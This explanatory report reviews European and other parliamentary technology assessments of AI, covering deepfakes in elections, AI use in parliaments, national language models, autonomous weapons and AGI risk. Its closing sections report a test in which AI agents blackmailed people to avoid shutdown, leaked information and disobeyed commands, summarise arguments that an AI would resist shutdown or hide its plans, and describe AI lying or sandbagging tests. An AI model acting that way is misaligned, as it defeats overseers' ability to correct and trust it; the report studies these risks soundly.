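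The Greek contribution raises the concern that employers' software could discriminate without anyone noticing. For example, prejudiced customers might give a worker low ratings, and an algorithm might use those ratings to end the worker's contract. A 2022 Greek law requires companies to tell staff what such a system bases its decisions on before the company first uses it.

The research bureau of the National Diet Library, which serves Japan's parliament, wrote the Japanese chapter. The bureau recalled that Japan had expected AI and robots to make up for a shrinking workforce, while other countries worried more about losing jobs. ChatGPT had since made white-collar work in Japan look less safe. Japan's copyright law was also unusually generous to AI developers. Since 2018 it has generally let them train models on copyrighted works without permission, even for commercial purposes, and copyright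 owners can't opt out. Some Japanese creators objected.

Danish members of parliament were mostly positive about generative AI, partly because it could help people with dyslexia write. They also feared that foreign governments would use it to influence Danish debate, but did not want rules against disinformation to restrict free speech.

These interviews are the most original part of the 2023 report, but they are weak evidence. According to the synthesis, most members of parliament called AI a tool with both benefits and risks, but talked mainly about risks when asked about democracy. The synthesis doesn't give the number of members who answered. Denmark's office interviewed six. Austria's office sent out its questions around the start of the summer recess and received only two of a possible five replies in time, one from a Green and one from a Social Democrat.

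The editors apparently didn't check the chapters against one another very closely. The Catalan chapter gives ChatGPT's size as 1.5 billion parameters, although TAB, whose staff helped edit the report, had put the figure at 175 billion six months earlier.

### Fake videos and real candidates

By October 2024, the offices had found many examples of AI in political campaigns, but no systematic use of it to influence elections and no lasting effect. EPTA warned that this did not prove the fears were exaggerated, because much AI-generated content circulates in private chats where researchers can't see it.

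Similar political deepfakes caused different reactions in different countries. In Switzerland, a member of parliament shared a deepfake of a colleague saying something she didn't believe, and the colleague filed civil and criminal complaints. In Catalonia, one party's election poster showed an AI-generated image of the Spanish prime minister kissing a separatist leader, and nobody complained to the electoral board. In Denmark, the politician Morten Messerschmidt posted a fake video of the prime minister abolishing Christmas and Easter as holidays, which he called satire. The Danish culture minister looked into using copyright law to ban deepfakes, while seven parties agreed to label their own deepfakes and not to imitate politicians without consent.

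Candidates in Japan used AI imitations of themselves to campaign. Tokyo's governor, Yuriko Koike, had an AI newsreader with her face and voice report on the city's policies during her re-election campaign. A rival used an AI system to answer voters' questions by phone and on YouTube. Such systems save money, but they may also tell voters things the candidate never meant to promise.

The Swiss office, TA-SWISS, had published a study of deepfakes in June 2024. The Swiss vote on individual policies as well as candidates, so a deepfake could affect a referendum too. The study recommended requiring platforms to delete or block a reported deepfake when there is good reason to suspect it is illegal, and letting users appeal. It also advised public bodies and other organisations to plan how to respond to a harmful deepfake. TA-SWISS didn't want to ban deepfakes altogether, because satire is protected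 speech.

The Norwegian and Dutch offices emphasised different dangers. Norway's board wanted more fact-checking, labels on AI-made content and a "psychological defence" function to identify foreign campaigns. The Dutch office, the Rathenau Instituut, warned against alarmist talk about disinformation, citing research showing that it can make people overestimate how common false information is and distrust accurate information. Both concerns are reasonable, since fakes can be rare and still do damage in a close election. A government could address both by funding fact-checkers without exaggerating how common fakes are.

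### From transcripts to welfare decisions

Most parliaments were using AI for routine work. Norway's parliament uses it to transcribe speeches in whichever of the two written forms of Norwegian a member prefers. In France, a language model summarises amendments to bills and assigns them to the right committee and ministry, which takes 15 minutes instead of six to ten hours. Some members experimented with ChatGPT. A Japanese opposition member asked the prime minister a question that ChatGPT had written, then compared his answer with the chatbot's. Two Dutch members filed a resolution on AI in education that ChatGPT had written.

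Governments disagreed about how freely officials should use tools such as ChatGPT. Denmark's digitalisation minister set only one firm limit, that a person must make the final decision. The Dutch government was much stricter, saying in December 2023 that officials should in principle not use such tools without a government contract, because most could not show that they complied with privacy and copyright law. A government survey had just found that many Dutch officials were already using them.

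Austria's chapter pays more attention to automated welfare, perhaps because of two controversies at the country's public employment service. In 2020 Austria's technology assessment office, the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA), published a study of an algorithm that the service planned to use to profile jobseekers, so that it could give them different levels of support. The plan was still before the courts in 2023. That year the service also released a ChatGPT-based careers chatbot, and critics found that it gave young men and women different advice.

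Norway's government worried instead that agencies were adopting AI too slowly. It wanted 80 percent of the public sector to use AI by 2025, but fewer than half of public agencies had any experience with it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Norway*, the Norwegian board argued that expecting each agency to find its own uses was inefficient. It proposed a national incubator to develop tools that many agencies could share, and a permanent working group to settle common questions, such as how reliable a chatbot must be before it advises the public.

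In Switzerland, AI's main attraction was translation, because committees debate in German, French and Italian and new members may struggle with technical discussions. The Norwegian editors wrote in their synthesis that Switzerland was close to introducing live AI translation in one chamber of its parliament, but according to the Swiss chapter, that chamber had only agreed to consider a project.

### Who should own the models?

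The third topic produced the most agreement. According to the synthesis, a few mostly American companies had the skills, data and computing power to build leading models, and many countries were responding with their own supercomputers and language models. Poland, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Japan had such projects.

Safeguards can be weaker in smaller languages, which was a practical reason to want models that work well in them. The research group AI Forensics tested whether Microsoft's Copilot would refuse questions about elections, as it was supposed to, and found that it blocked 90 percent of those in English but only 28 percent of those in Dutch. Researchers in Norway found that training Norwegian models on copyrighted material such as books improved them, though training on fiction alone made their grammar and punctuation worse.

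A national model also has to be good enough for people to choose it. The developers of the Dutch model, GPT-NL, had €13.5 million and asked owners for permission to use their data. They did not know how they would compete with companies that simply collect text from the internet. The Norwegian board wanted a public agency to offer Norwegian models as a public service. The synthesis went further, claiming that energy and water systems that rely on AI will largely need domestic models for security reasons. It offered no evidence, and a weak domestic model could be less secure than a strong foreign one.

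The Rathenau Instituut focused more on regulation. The Dutch government had asked it for a study of generative AI, which it published as a short report called a "scan". Among other things, the institute recommended making it possible to take harmful applications off the market. The government drew on the scan for its January 2024 policy on generative AI, but the institute found the planned actions too vague and wanted stronger supervisory bodies.

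### Six countries side by side

The table compares six chapters of the 2024 report. The last column gives the office's own proposals, not its government's.

| Country | Harm stressed | Law relied on | AI in parliament | Office's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Deepfakes that disrupt democracy; biased public services | EU AI Act and GDPR | Translation, coding, trials of transcription | None yet on generative AI; study for parliament unfinished |
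| Netherlands | Damage to public debate and rights; alarmism about disinformation | EU AI Act, GDPR and Digital Services Act | A resolution written by ChatGPT; a class on ChatGPT for members | Power to withdraw harmful AI; stronger supervisors |
| Norway (outside the EU) | Disinformation; dependence on foreign companies | GDPR and the EU AI Act, through the European Economic Area | Transcription | AI incubator; fact-checking; public language models |
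| Switzerland (outside the EU) | Deepfakes in elections and referendums | Existing laws for each sector | Pilot of live transcription; tests of a research tool and a chatbot | Duties for platforms; plans for responding to deepfakes |
| United Kingdom (outside the EU) | Loss of trust; politicians dismissing real evidence as fake | Online Safety Act; existing data and equality laws | Finding leads, shortening reports, helping to write speeches | None; POST reports experts' ideas |
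| Japan | Unintended messages from AI candidates; unclear responsibility for decisions | Government guidelines; bill expected in 2025 | Live captions; a question written by ChatGPT | None on campaigns; warnings about data and monitoring in local government |

The table is fairly reliable on law. For example, Norway and Switzerland are outside the EU, but Norway was preparing to apply the AI Act while Switzerland was still studying how the Act would affect it. The table also shows what each office considered worth mentioning in autumn 2024.

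The national chapters can't show which country was most worried about AI or had the most deepfakes, because each office chose its own evidence and some had very little. ITA reported that it had seen no AI in Austrian campaigning apart from hints in a few news articles, but it was writing before the 2024 election campaign had ended. GAO wrote that it had not assessed AI in campaigns and listed four bills before Congress, so its chapter contains almost nothing about the American debate.

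Some of the agreement may come from the questions the offices were given. The Norwegian template stated that access to AI would be crucial for "industrial competitiveness, scientific excellence, and high-quality public services", and its questions specifically mentioned supercomputers and language models. The synthesis gives the same three reasons why access matters. The national projects are real, but the 19 offices did not independently choose these as the most important issues.

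The figures need checking too. The Norwegian authors counted 130 public-sector AI projects in total, but their numbers for agencies under just four ministries add up to 307.

### Energy, then transport

EPTA has not published a joint report on AI since 2024. The next joint report, *Transforming the energy mix* (2025), had 20 contributors and covered energy policy. The 2026 conference, held in Athens in November, was about sustainable urban mobility (EPTA, 2026).

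EPTA's *Directors' Meeting in Thessaloniki 2026* (2026) records that in April 2026 the directors of the member offices discussed the results of a questionnaire they had filled in about using AI tools in their own work. Individual offices have continued to study AI, including its use in science in Japan and in the cultural and media industries in Germany. But the most recent joint comparison of national policies dates from October 2024. Its American chapter describes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as current policy, and President Trump revoked that order three months after the comparison was published.

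## What did the assessments say about military AI and autonomous weapons?

EPTA's joint reports on AI dealt with civilian uses, but some of its members have studied military ones. TAB assessed autonomous weapons most thoroughly, in a study of about 180 pages that the Bundestag published in October 2020. TAB doubted that such weapons could obey the laws of war in the foreseeable future, and warned that they could escalate a crisis before anyone had time to stop it. POST covered the same controversy in 2022 without taking a side. That year, GAO's auditors examined only how well the US Defense Department was developing and managing its AI.

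### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

In 2012 the US Defense Department defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. TAB used a stricter definition in *Autonome Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020), which required the weapon to work with little or no human control and also to cope with unforeseen events in a complex, changing environment. TAB thought no existing weapon met this definition.

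The Israeli drone Harpy, developed in the 1990s, falls between the two definitions. Its crew sends it to an area, where it searches for radar signals that match those in its memory. When it finds one, it dives into the source and explodes. Nobody picks the particular radar, so Harpy seems to fit the American definition. But if doing a task without outside help were enough, a landmine would be autonomous too. Because Harpy has little computing power and follows a fairly rigid program, many experts call it automated instead of autonomous.

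The Defense Department also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has chosen. "The enemy radars in this valley" might count as a specific group, which would make Harpy semi-autonomous. TAB found the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons unconvincing, because a semi-autonomous weapon could have all the technology it needs to operate alone. The dispute is also political, because negotiators often assume that a treaty will restrict whatever the definition covers, so their governments prefer definitions that exclude the weapons they want to keep.

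Partly for this reason, the debate has moved from the weapon to the people controlling it. TAB reproduced a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Who selects the target? | Who decides to attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person | A person |
| 2 | A person, from the weapon's suggestions | A person |
| 3 | The weapon | The weapon, if a person approves |
| 4 | The weapon | The weapon, unless a person stops it |
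| 5 | The weapon | The weapon |

Many campaign groups and some governments want a rule of "meaningful human control". The rule would allow an attack only if the person planning it has adequate information about its aim, effects and context, a person actively starts it, and those responsible can be held to account. Harpy's crew start the attack and their commander can be held to account, but Harpy may not meet the first condition, because the crew and commander may not know who will be beside the radar when the drone arrives.

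The United States rejects this wording and prefers "appropriate levels of human judgement", arguing that less human involvement sometimes makes a weapon faster and more precise. The UK government uses "context-appropriate human involvement". POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022) reports that campaigners asked how anyone would assess that.

### What the technology could do in 2020

Most unmanned weapons were remote-controlled drones. TAB estimated that at least 30 countries had advanced armed drones and that ten had used them in combat. These drones could usually fly and navigate by themselves, but a person fired the weapons.

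Militaries wanted more autonomy mainly because an autonomous weapon needs no radio link, which an enemy can jam or trace, and doesn't have to wait for a person to react. Working without a radio link is especially useful under water, where communication is difficult. On land, obstacles and rough ground make autonomy much harder. The US military was also working on swarms. In one test, a fighter jet released 103 tiny drones that then manoeuvred together. In another, one person supervised 13 boats as they found and surrounded an intruder.

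Recognising targets was a weak point. A system might calculate that a heat signature is a 95 percent match for a certain type of tank, and then simply treat the object as an enemy tank. Developers didn't have enough good training images to cover all the conditions of a real battle. Image recognition software also made mistakes that no person would, and changing a single pixel could be enough to make it misidentify a picture.

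### Could such a weapon obey the law?

International humanitarian law limits how armies may fight. TAB tested autonomous weapons against its three main principles.

The first is distinction, which means attacking only military targets and sparing soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Software can identify a warship fairly easily, but an experienced sailor might notice from the smoke and the angle of the hull that the ship is in distress and no longer a lawful target. TAB also found it hard to imagine how a wounded soldier would surrender to a machine.

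Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that machines could tell soldiers from civilians better than people can, because machines don't get tired or take revenge. TAB questioned the comparison. In thick fog, for example, a machine that only occasionally identifies its target correctly might still do better than a person, but that would hardly justify the attack.

The second principle, proportionality, requires that expected harm to civilians not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. American forces already used a program called Bugsplat to choose and guide munitions in ways that minimised unintended damage. Deciding whether the military advantage justifies the damage is much harder, because a target's value changes. Destroying an enemy's communications may be vital at the start of a war but disastrous when both sides are about to negotiate. TAB seriously doubted that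 software could make this judgement in the foreseeable future.

Precaution, the third principle, requires an attacker to choose the least harmful means available and, where possible, to warn civilians. TAB thought this was the principle machines were most likely to be able to follow. But circumstances change between planning and firing, so a person or machine has to check again immediately before an attack that it meets all three principles.

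One possible compromise is "boxed autonomy", in which a commander makes the legal judgement in advance for a limited area and time. The German air defence system MANTIS already works roughly like this. In automatic mode it can shoot at incoming threats within about 20 kilometres, and its operator decides when to switch that mode on and off. Boxed autonomy suits the open sea, where there are few civilians, better than a crowded city, where an army has the most reason to send machines instead of soldiers.

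TAB also considered who would be responsible for an unlawful attack. It found little merit in the idea that nobody would be, since someone has to activate the weapon. In response to the study, Vöneky (2020), a professor of international law at Freiburg, pointed out that states using autonomous weapons must follow the existing law of war. But if nobody could have foreseen what the weapon did, a court might struggle to find anyone negligent. TAB therefore suggested making states liable for the damage regardless of fault, as a 1972 treaty does when a space object falls to earth.

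Some critics would object even to a weapon that followed every rule, because they believe letting a machine decide to kill people violates human dignity. TAB took this objection seriously but noted that it rests on contested philosophical assumptions. It thought the ethical doubts about autonomous weapons clearly outweighed the arguments in their favour, but that ethics alone could not settle the question.

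### How a war could start by accident

TAB adopted the term "flash war", which the American analyst Paul Scharre coined for a military equivalent of the sudden crashes that automated trading has caused on financial markets. In one version, two fleets of autonomous weapons monitor each other closely during a crisis. One misclassifies an unclear event as an attack and fires, the other fires back, and the fighting spreads before any officer understands what has happened. The two sides can't test beforehand how their systems would interact, because neither will show the other its software.

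TAB also gave the opposing arguments. Autonomous systems could collect information faster, giving leaders more time to think. Governments might use force more readily if their own soldiers were safe, but this is less likely against an equally strong enemy that could retaliate.

TAB's example of an arms race involved a drone that could fly up to 1,500 nautical miles from an aircraft carrier. The carrier could attack targets on land while staying well outside the 810-mile range of China's DF-21D anti-ship missile. TAB expected the defending side to respond by developing longer-range missiles.

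Nuclear weapons make this competition more dangerous. Autonomous weapons might one day find and destroy missile silos and submarines. A nuclear power that merely suspected a rival of planning this could fear losing its ability to strike back. These were scenarios whose likelihood TAB could not estimate, but they showed why governments might want to talk to each other before a crisis.

### The arms control options

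The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which had 125 member states in 2020. TAB's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2020), a short English version of the study, reported broad agreement that no weapon should decide to use force against people without any human intervention. States agreed on little else, as some wanted a ban, some preferred voluntary measures, and others thought it too early to act.

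TAB set out several ways for Germany to proceed:

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep negotiating under the UN convention | Brings the main military powers together | Any member can block a decision, and the weapons may spread in the meantime |
| Form a coalition outside it, as supporters of the ban on anti-personnel mines did | Can move faster, and others may join later | Hardly useful if the leading military powers stay out |
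| Give up autonomous weapons unilaterally | Needs nobody else's consent and sets an example | Other countries may not follow |
| Start with a weak agreement and strengthen it, as states did to protect the ozone layer | Easier to join | Restricts little at first |
| Control exports | Existing agreements already cover some components | Companies develop much of the technology for civilian use |

Any of these agreements would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but autonomy is mostly software.

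TAB went beyond its usual neutral list of options here. It said that continuing to work through the UN convention was "advisable" for Germany, and that governments urgently needed to find solutions before the weapons became established. But the German government's coalition agreement already supported outlawing autonomous weapons, as TAB had noted when it invited experts to contribute, so TAB was mainly advising on how to reach a goal the government had already set.

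### What the Bundestag did with the study

The research committee proposed the topic and commissioned the study in 2017. Members from all six parliamentary groups signed a foreword that called it a valuable basis for parliament's coming work on the subject. Such broad agreement is unusual, but the members were endorsing the study's usefulness rather than a ban.

TAB had largely finished the study by the end of 2018 and added only notes on some later events, so parts of it were almost two years old when it appeared. A public discussion with experts followed on 4 November 2020. TAB's *Autonomous weapon systems* page lists coverage by German radio, *Der Spiegel* and the news agency dpa, whose headline was about experts warning of a loss of control. The study got attention, but it is harder to show that it changed German policy, which had favoured a ban before TAB began.

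Two technology assessment notes from the Austrian parliament, on warfare (Österreichisches Parlament, 2021) and security robots (Österreichisches Parlament, 2017), also cite it in versions updated in November 2022.

### Should the weapons exist, or should the army buy them better?

TAB asked whether it could be acceptable to let machines decide whom to kill. POST reported the views of governments and the public. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, 83 states supported a binding treaty and 12 did not. The UK was among the governments that considered existing law adequate. In a survey the group commissioned in 28 countries, 62 percent of people opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 56 percent in the UK.

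POST added evidence that TAB did not have. In a war game run by the American research organisation RAND, widespread AI and autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, partly because decisions came faster. One report estimated that 89 countries had automatic air defences. In a 2020 survey of Australian military personnel, 30 percent were unwilling to serve alongside potentially lethal robots that decide how to use force within a set area. Such robots are close to the boxed autonomy that some experts had hoped would be more acceptable.

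POST's most useful observation was that software that only recommends targets can raise many of the same ethical problems as an armed drone, because people rely on it too much or have too little time to check it. Most treaty proposals focus on the weapon, so they could easily fail to cover such software.

Parliament's AI in Weapon Systems Committee later went further than POST could, in an inquiry report published in December 2023. The report found that the government's practice had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible", according to the committee's announcement, *Government warned to proceed with caution on AI in autonomous weapons*.

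GAO published two audit reports on military AI in early 2022. It found that most of the AI intended for combat was still in development, that the Defense Department was short of usable data and trained staff, and that the department's list of AI projects was incomplete. GAO recommended improving the list and the department's AI strategies. Members of Congress could learn from these audits whether the department knew what it was buying, which TAB could not have found out from public sources. GAO did not assess whether a weapon should be allowed to choose its own targets.

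STOA's main contribution was *Innovative technologies shaping the 2040 battlefield*, which RAND Europe wrote in 2021. It covers AI and robotics alongside other technologies and is mostly about how Europe should prepare for them. The European Parliament had called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, and the EU's AI Act excludes military systems.

### What has happened since

TAB was right about why armies would want autonomy. In Ukraine both sides jam radio signals heavily, so developers have built drones that keep steering towards a target after losing contact with the pilot. TAB had also suggested nets as a cheap defence against small drones, and both armies have since hung them over roads. But it expected powerful autonomous weapons to take a lot of time and money to develop, and paid less attention to what large numbers of cheap ones could do.

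The war in Gaza fits POST's warning better. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to list suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him they often spent about 20 seconds approving a target. The army denied using AI to identify militants. If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved each attack but had little of the information needed for meaningful human control.

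Britain's defence ministry has also committed £1.8 billion until 2030 to a "digital targeting web", according to Drone Wars' *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*. The ministry wants this software to help rank targets and assign them to weapons, under human supervision. Drone Wars campaigns against such systems, but these figures come from the government's investment plan.

POST and GAO both returned to the subject in 2026, POST in May with its briefing on a military targeting system and GAO in October with its audit of the Defense Department's AI uses. TAB had recommended continuous monitoring because the findings of its 2020 study could soon be out of date, but its project page lists no follow-up study.

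The UN talks have been as slow as TAB predicted. In December 2023 supporters of new rules took the issue to the General Assembly, where no single country can block a decision, and won a first resolution by 152 votes to four. The resolution called for a report on the subject but did not restrict any weapon.

The United States and China moved closer to a common position in November 2026, at least in words. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

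No written statement from the talks contained the agreement that Bessent described, so it is unclear what "involved" means. The word can describe both an officer who approves every shot and one who switches MANTIS to automatic and watches.

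## What did the reports say about AGI and catastrophic risk?

AGI, or general AI at or above human level, was a minor subject in most of the offices' reports. Authors who discussed it usually thought it distant or unlikely. The main exception is a collection of essays that STOA published in 2018. One contributor explained in detail how a highly capable AI could escape human control, and another called the idea a fantasy. Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people can't easily restore it, got more attention from 2025, after a test in which AI agents tried to avoid shutdown.

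### Film robots and forecasts

De Ganay and Gillot brought the subject up in OPECST's 2017 report mainly to reassure people that superhuman AI was not close.

Sabatou and colleagues recalled in 2024 that OPECST's rapporteurs had also heard the opposing view, meeting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* warns that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In January 2015, about 700 prominent people, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, had signed an open letter on AI's dangers. Russell told the rapporteurs that the campaigners had made good use of Hawking and that the operation had been a success. His remark doesn't show whether the warning is true, though it may have made the warning look like a publicity exercise.

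In March 2018, GAO defined general AI as a system with intelligence comparable to a person's, "or beyond", across the range of situations people deal with. It gave two fictional examples, the computer HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the android Data from *Star Trek*. GAO reported that some observers thought general AI was unlikely for decades, and it suggested that policymakers use the time to deal with the AI already arriving.

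GAO's chief scientist, Tim Persons, went further in a podcast, GAO's *Technology Assessment* (2018). When the host mentioned Skynet, the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, Persons said such films were fun but "not the reality". He said the main lesson was "be not afraid" and recommended being "concerned but not overly concerned". He also said that important decisions in criminal justice need wisdom beyond what a machine "can or will have". GAO's report had only repeated a forecast about the coming decades, so Persons was much more confident than its evidence justified.

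### Should we fear artificial intelligence?

María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a member of the European Parliament, asked STOA to hold an event on whether people could be optimistic about AI. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker opened it on 19 October 2017 by arguing that human life is getting better, and researchers from four disciplines responded (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2018). They then set out their positions in the Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), which also appeared in Spanish as *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018).

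STOA let the essayists write what they wanted, so the essays contain their own opinions and not STOA's findings. In her foreword, Giménez Barbat favoured the optimists. She warned against legislating for problems that don't exist and called the fear of a hostile superintelligence exaggerated.

### Bentley: intelligence is hard work

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, argued that AI can't run out of control because making it more intelligent is slow and difficult. He said an AI improves only when someone gives it harder problems and rewards success. Even if a police number-plate reader could rewrite its own software, it would still only read number plates, because nothing would push it to learn anything else. He also argued that every new kind of problem needs a new design, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no method beats all others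 on every possible problem.

Bentley also expected testing to hold AI back. An AI that sorts objects by colour and recognises ten colours must be tested on ten kinds of object. A second feature with ten possible values raises that to 100 kinds, and a total of 100 such features raises it to 10 to the power of 100, which is too many to test. He wanted politicians to work on practical matters, such as certifying self-driving cars, and thought people could die if scare stories distracted them.

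Bentley's call for certification was sensible, but his case against superintelligence is weak. The theorem covers every conceivable problem, including ones with no pattern, so one method could still do well on the problems people actually have. The testing argument shows that a very capable AI would be hard to make reliable, but an unreliable AI can still be dangerous. Bentley also wrote that no AI could use the same method to process speech, drive a car and learn a complex video game. In April 2026, however, Patrick Pérez told OPECST about general models that work with text, images, sound and robots' perceptions.

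### Brundage: optimism with conditions

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at Oxford, wrote about what people could gain from advanced AI. In *Scaling Up Humanity*, he noted that experts' expectations ranged from extremely good to extremely bad, "even risking human extinction".

Brundage's optimism depended on several conditions. People would have to solve the "control problem", which means making sure AI systems pursue the goals people want, without misunderstanding them or resisting control. Companies and countries would have to avoid racing each other at the expense of safety, and stop a small group from gaining too much wealth and power.

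If all that went well, AI could speed up science, help countries check that others are keeping their agreements, and let people live well without having to work. Brundage thought AI would probably be able to do every human task eventually, and reported that many experts expected this within the century. But he said nobody could be sure that people would survive to enjoy these benefits. A government might also use automated surveillance to make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow.

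His essay provides no evidence that anyone will solve the hardest problems, because he assumed they were solved in order to look at the benefits. It is easy to misread on this point.

### Häggström: how a harmless goal could kill everyone

Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, took mass unemployment and autonomous weapons seriously, but spent most of his essay on superintelligence, a machine that clearly outperforms people in everything we call intelligence. He asked whether anyone would ever build one and what it would do. Bentley thought nobody would build one. Pinker disputed that it would do harm, arguing that engineers could simply avoid building a machine that would do anything to survive.

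Häggström replied to Bentley that the human brain solves an open-ended range of problems, so a general problem-solver is clearly possible. He added that evolution is unlikely to have found the most intelligent possible arrangement of matter. Häggström cited a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, whose estimates for human-level AI varied enormously, with a median of 2050. He concluded that superintelligence might come within decades, within centuries or never, and that Bentley's certainty required dogmatic faith.

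To explain the danger, Häggström used a thought experiment of Bostrom's. An AI runs a paper clip factory, and its only goal is to make as many clips as possible. Its engineers keep improving it until it can improve itself, and it becomes superintelligent. It then turns the whole planet, including the people, into paper clips. The story is deliberately absurd, but it illustrates two general claims:

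- Almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence. A brilliant machine need not realise that making clips is a silly goal, because intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are.
- Certain intermediate goals help with almost every final goal. The machine can make more clips if it stays switched on, gets more resources, improves itself and keeps people from changing its goal. If people would object to its plans, it also has a reason to hide them until nobody can stop it.

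His second claim, a reply to Pinker, is that nobody has to program a machine to preserve itself, because surviving helps it do almost anything else.

Häggström wanted more research on alignment, which means giving AI goals that people would endorse. Researchers have to find out how to give a machine goals, and someone has to decide which ones. He wanted this work to start early because it might take decades. He admitted that his theory was not mathematically proven. It assumes that a real AI would pursue a goal consistently, and no system in 2018 was capable enough to test that.

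### Metzinger: bans and a charter

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, of the University of Mainz, focused on EU policy. He expected strict safety rules to drive AI research to countries with lax ones, much as companies move profits to avoid tax. He therefore recommended drawing up a European charter on AI immediately and negotiating a global one. He also wanted the EU to ban research on its territory into autonomous offensive weapons.

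Metzinger's most unusual worry was that AI might become conscious and suffer. Software is easy to copy, so the total amount of suffering could grow very quickly. He called for a ban on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or risks doing so. Such a ban would be hard to enforce because researchers disagree about how to recognise consciousness in a machine. Metzinger asked the EU to fund work on this question.

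Metzinger also asked when scientists should abandon a line of research altogether. One of his examples was AI that improves itself explosively without being reliably aligned with human values. He compared this with experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which flu researchers had once paused voluntarily. He later published an expanded version of the essay in *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*.

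The collection gave members of the European Parliament a serious argument that AI could destroy humanity and the main objections to it. It didn't report how many experts agreed with each author.

### Robots centuries from now

A year later, the STOA official who had introduced the essays wrote about the subject very differently. In *Why artificial intelligence matters*, Boucher (2019) contrasted tools for diagnosing cancer with self-replicating robots that might have extreme effects on humanity "centuries from now". He called this "a speculated and unlikely future". A companion briefing, *How artificial intelligence works* (Boucher, 2019), said the robots might enslave humanity.

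Boucher was right to want people to ground their arguments in specific methods, contexts, timeframes and probabilities. But "centuries from now" is also a forecast, and it is hard to reconcile with the survey Häggström had cited. Häggström's argument also didn't depend on robots that copy themselves. A member who read only the 2019 briefings could easily have thought the worry was about robots in the distant future.

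Germany's Enquete Commission, which was not a technology assessment body, also treated human-level AI as remote in 2020. TAB's 2023 paper on ChatGPT and EPTA's two joint reports focused on nearer-term problems, such as disinformation. An office worried about AGI would probably have had to raise it unprompted in its EPTA chapter.

POST has covered loss of control inconsistently. The House of Lords Library cites POST's December 2023 explainer, along with a government guide, for the view that future autonomous AI could evade human oversight and control. The key points of POST's January 2024 policy briefing do not mention this risk.

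### OPECST ranks the dangers

OPECST returned to the subject in 2024 and gave it about 11 pages. Sabatou and colleagues defined AGI as AI that can do any human cognitive task, and the "singularity" as the point at which AI surpasses people in everything. They considered AGI possible but far from certain, the singularity less likely, and a danger to humanity's existence less likely still.

This ranking is logical if AI could endanger humanity only after a singularity, and a singularity requires AGI. But it doesn't show that the danger is small. For illustration, if AGI had an 80 percent chance of arriving and then a 50 percent chance of leading to a singularity, and a singularity had a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would be an alarming 8 percent. The rapporteurs gave no probabilities.

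The rapporteurs were also inconsistent about timing. They saw no rational basis for predicting AGI in the short or medium term, but wrote that it would be fairly likely if the "scaling laws" held. These laws describe how models improve as developers use more computing power and data. The rapporteurs stressed that this was only a conjecture and that progress might level off. They quoted the computer scientist Gérard Berry, who compared AGI to the perfect storage of electricity, which people keep hoping for and never get.

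They should have been more careful with their evidence of rapid progress. They wrote that GPT-4 had reached the level of a mathematics researcher. Their source was Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. He had commented on GPT-4's score on MATH, a test he created from school competition problems. A high score on that test doesn't show that a model can do research, though later models did reach a researcher's level.

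The report sorts people into three groups. "Techno-pessimists", a label taken from OPECST's 2017 report, see AI as a threat to humanity's existence, moderate pessimists think the threat can be prevented, and techno-optimists see no such threat. The report also links the pessimists to transhumanism, the movement to enhance people through technology, because some of them want to upgrade humans to keep up with AI.

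Despite that link, the worry does not seem limited to a small movement. The rapporteurs also named Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, among the signatories of a March 2023 open letter. They presented the letter as a call for a moratorium on AI research, but it asked only for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

The rapporteurs accepted that specialists' concern was a good reason to examine their arguments, but none of the rapporteurs' 18 recommendations was specifically about AGI.

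### Blackmail in a test

GAO reported in its September 2025 Spotlight on AI agents that agents in one test had tried to blackmail people to avoid shutdown. This resembles Häggström's prediction that a machine would try to stay switched on, whatever its goal. GAO listed the behaviour as an unintended consequence and asked what monitoring could detect it. The Spotlight doesn't mention AGI or extinction, though it is only two pages long.

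The House of Lords Library went into more detail in a briefing for a short debate on 8 January 2026, though the briefing was not a technology assessment. The debate was on a question from Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, about what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. The head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, had warned in October 2025 that autonomous AI might one day evade human control, but said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

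The Library described what is probably the same test. Researchers gave AI models harmless business goals in a made-up company, and the models resorted to blackmail, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. GAO had not mentioned the made-up company, an omission that matters because a staged test shows what models may do under pressure but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

Drawing on the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, the Library explained that people could lose control in two ways:

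- Passive loss of control happens when people stop supervising AI properly. Its decisions may be too fast or complex to follow, people may trust it too much, or competition may push organisations to automate more than they can oversee.
- Active loss of control happens when an AI system undermines supervision. Someone may have designed it to do so, or its goals may differ from what its developers intended. It might lie, or deliberately do badly in tests to hide what it can do.

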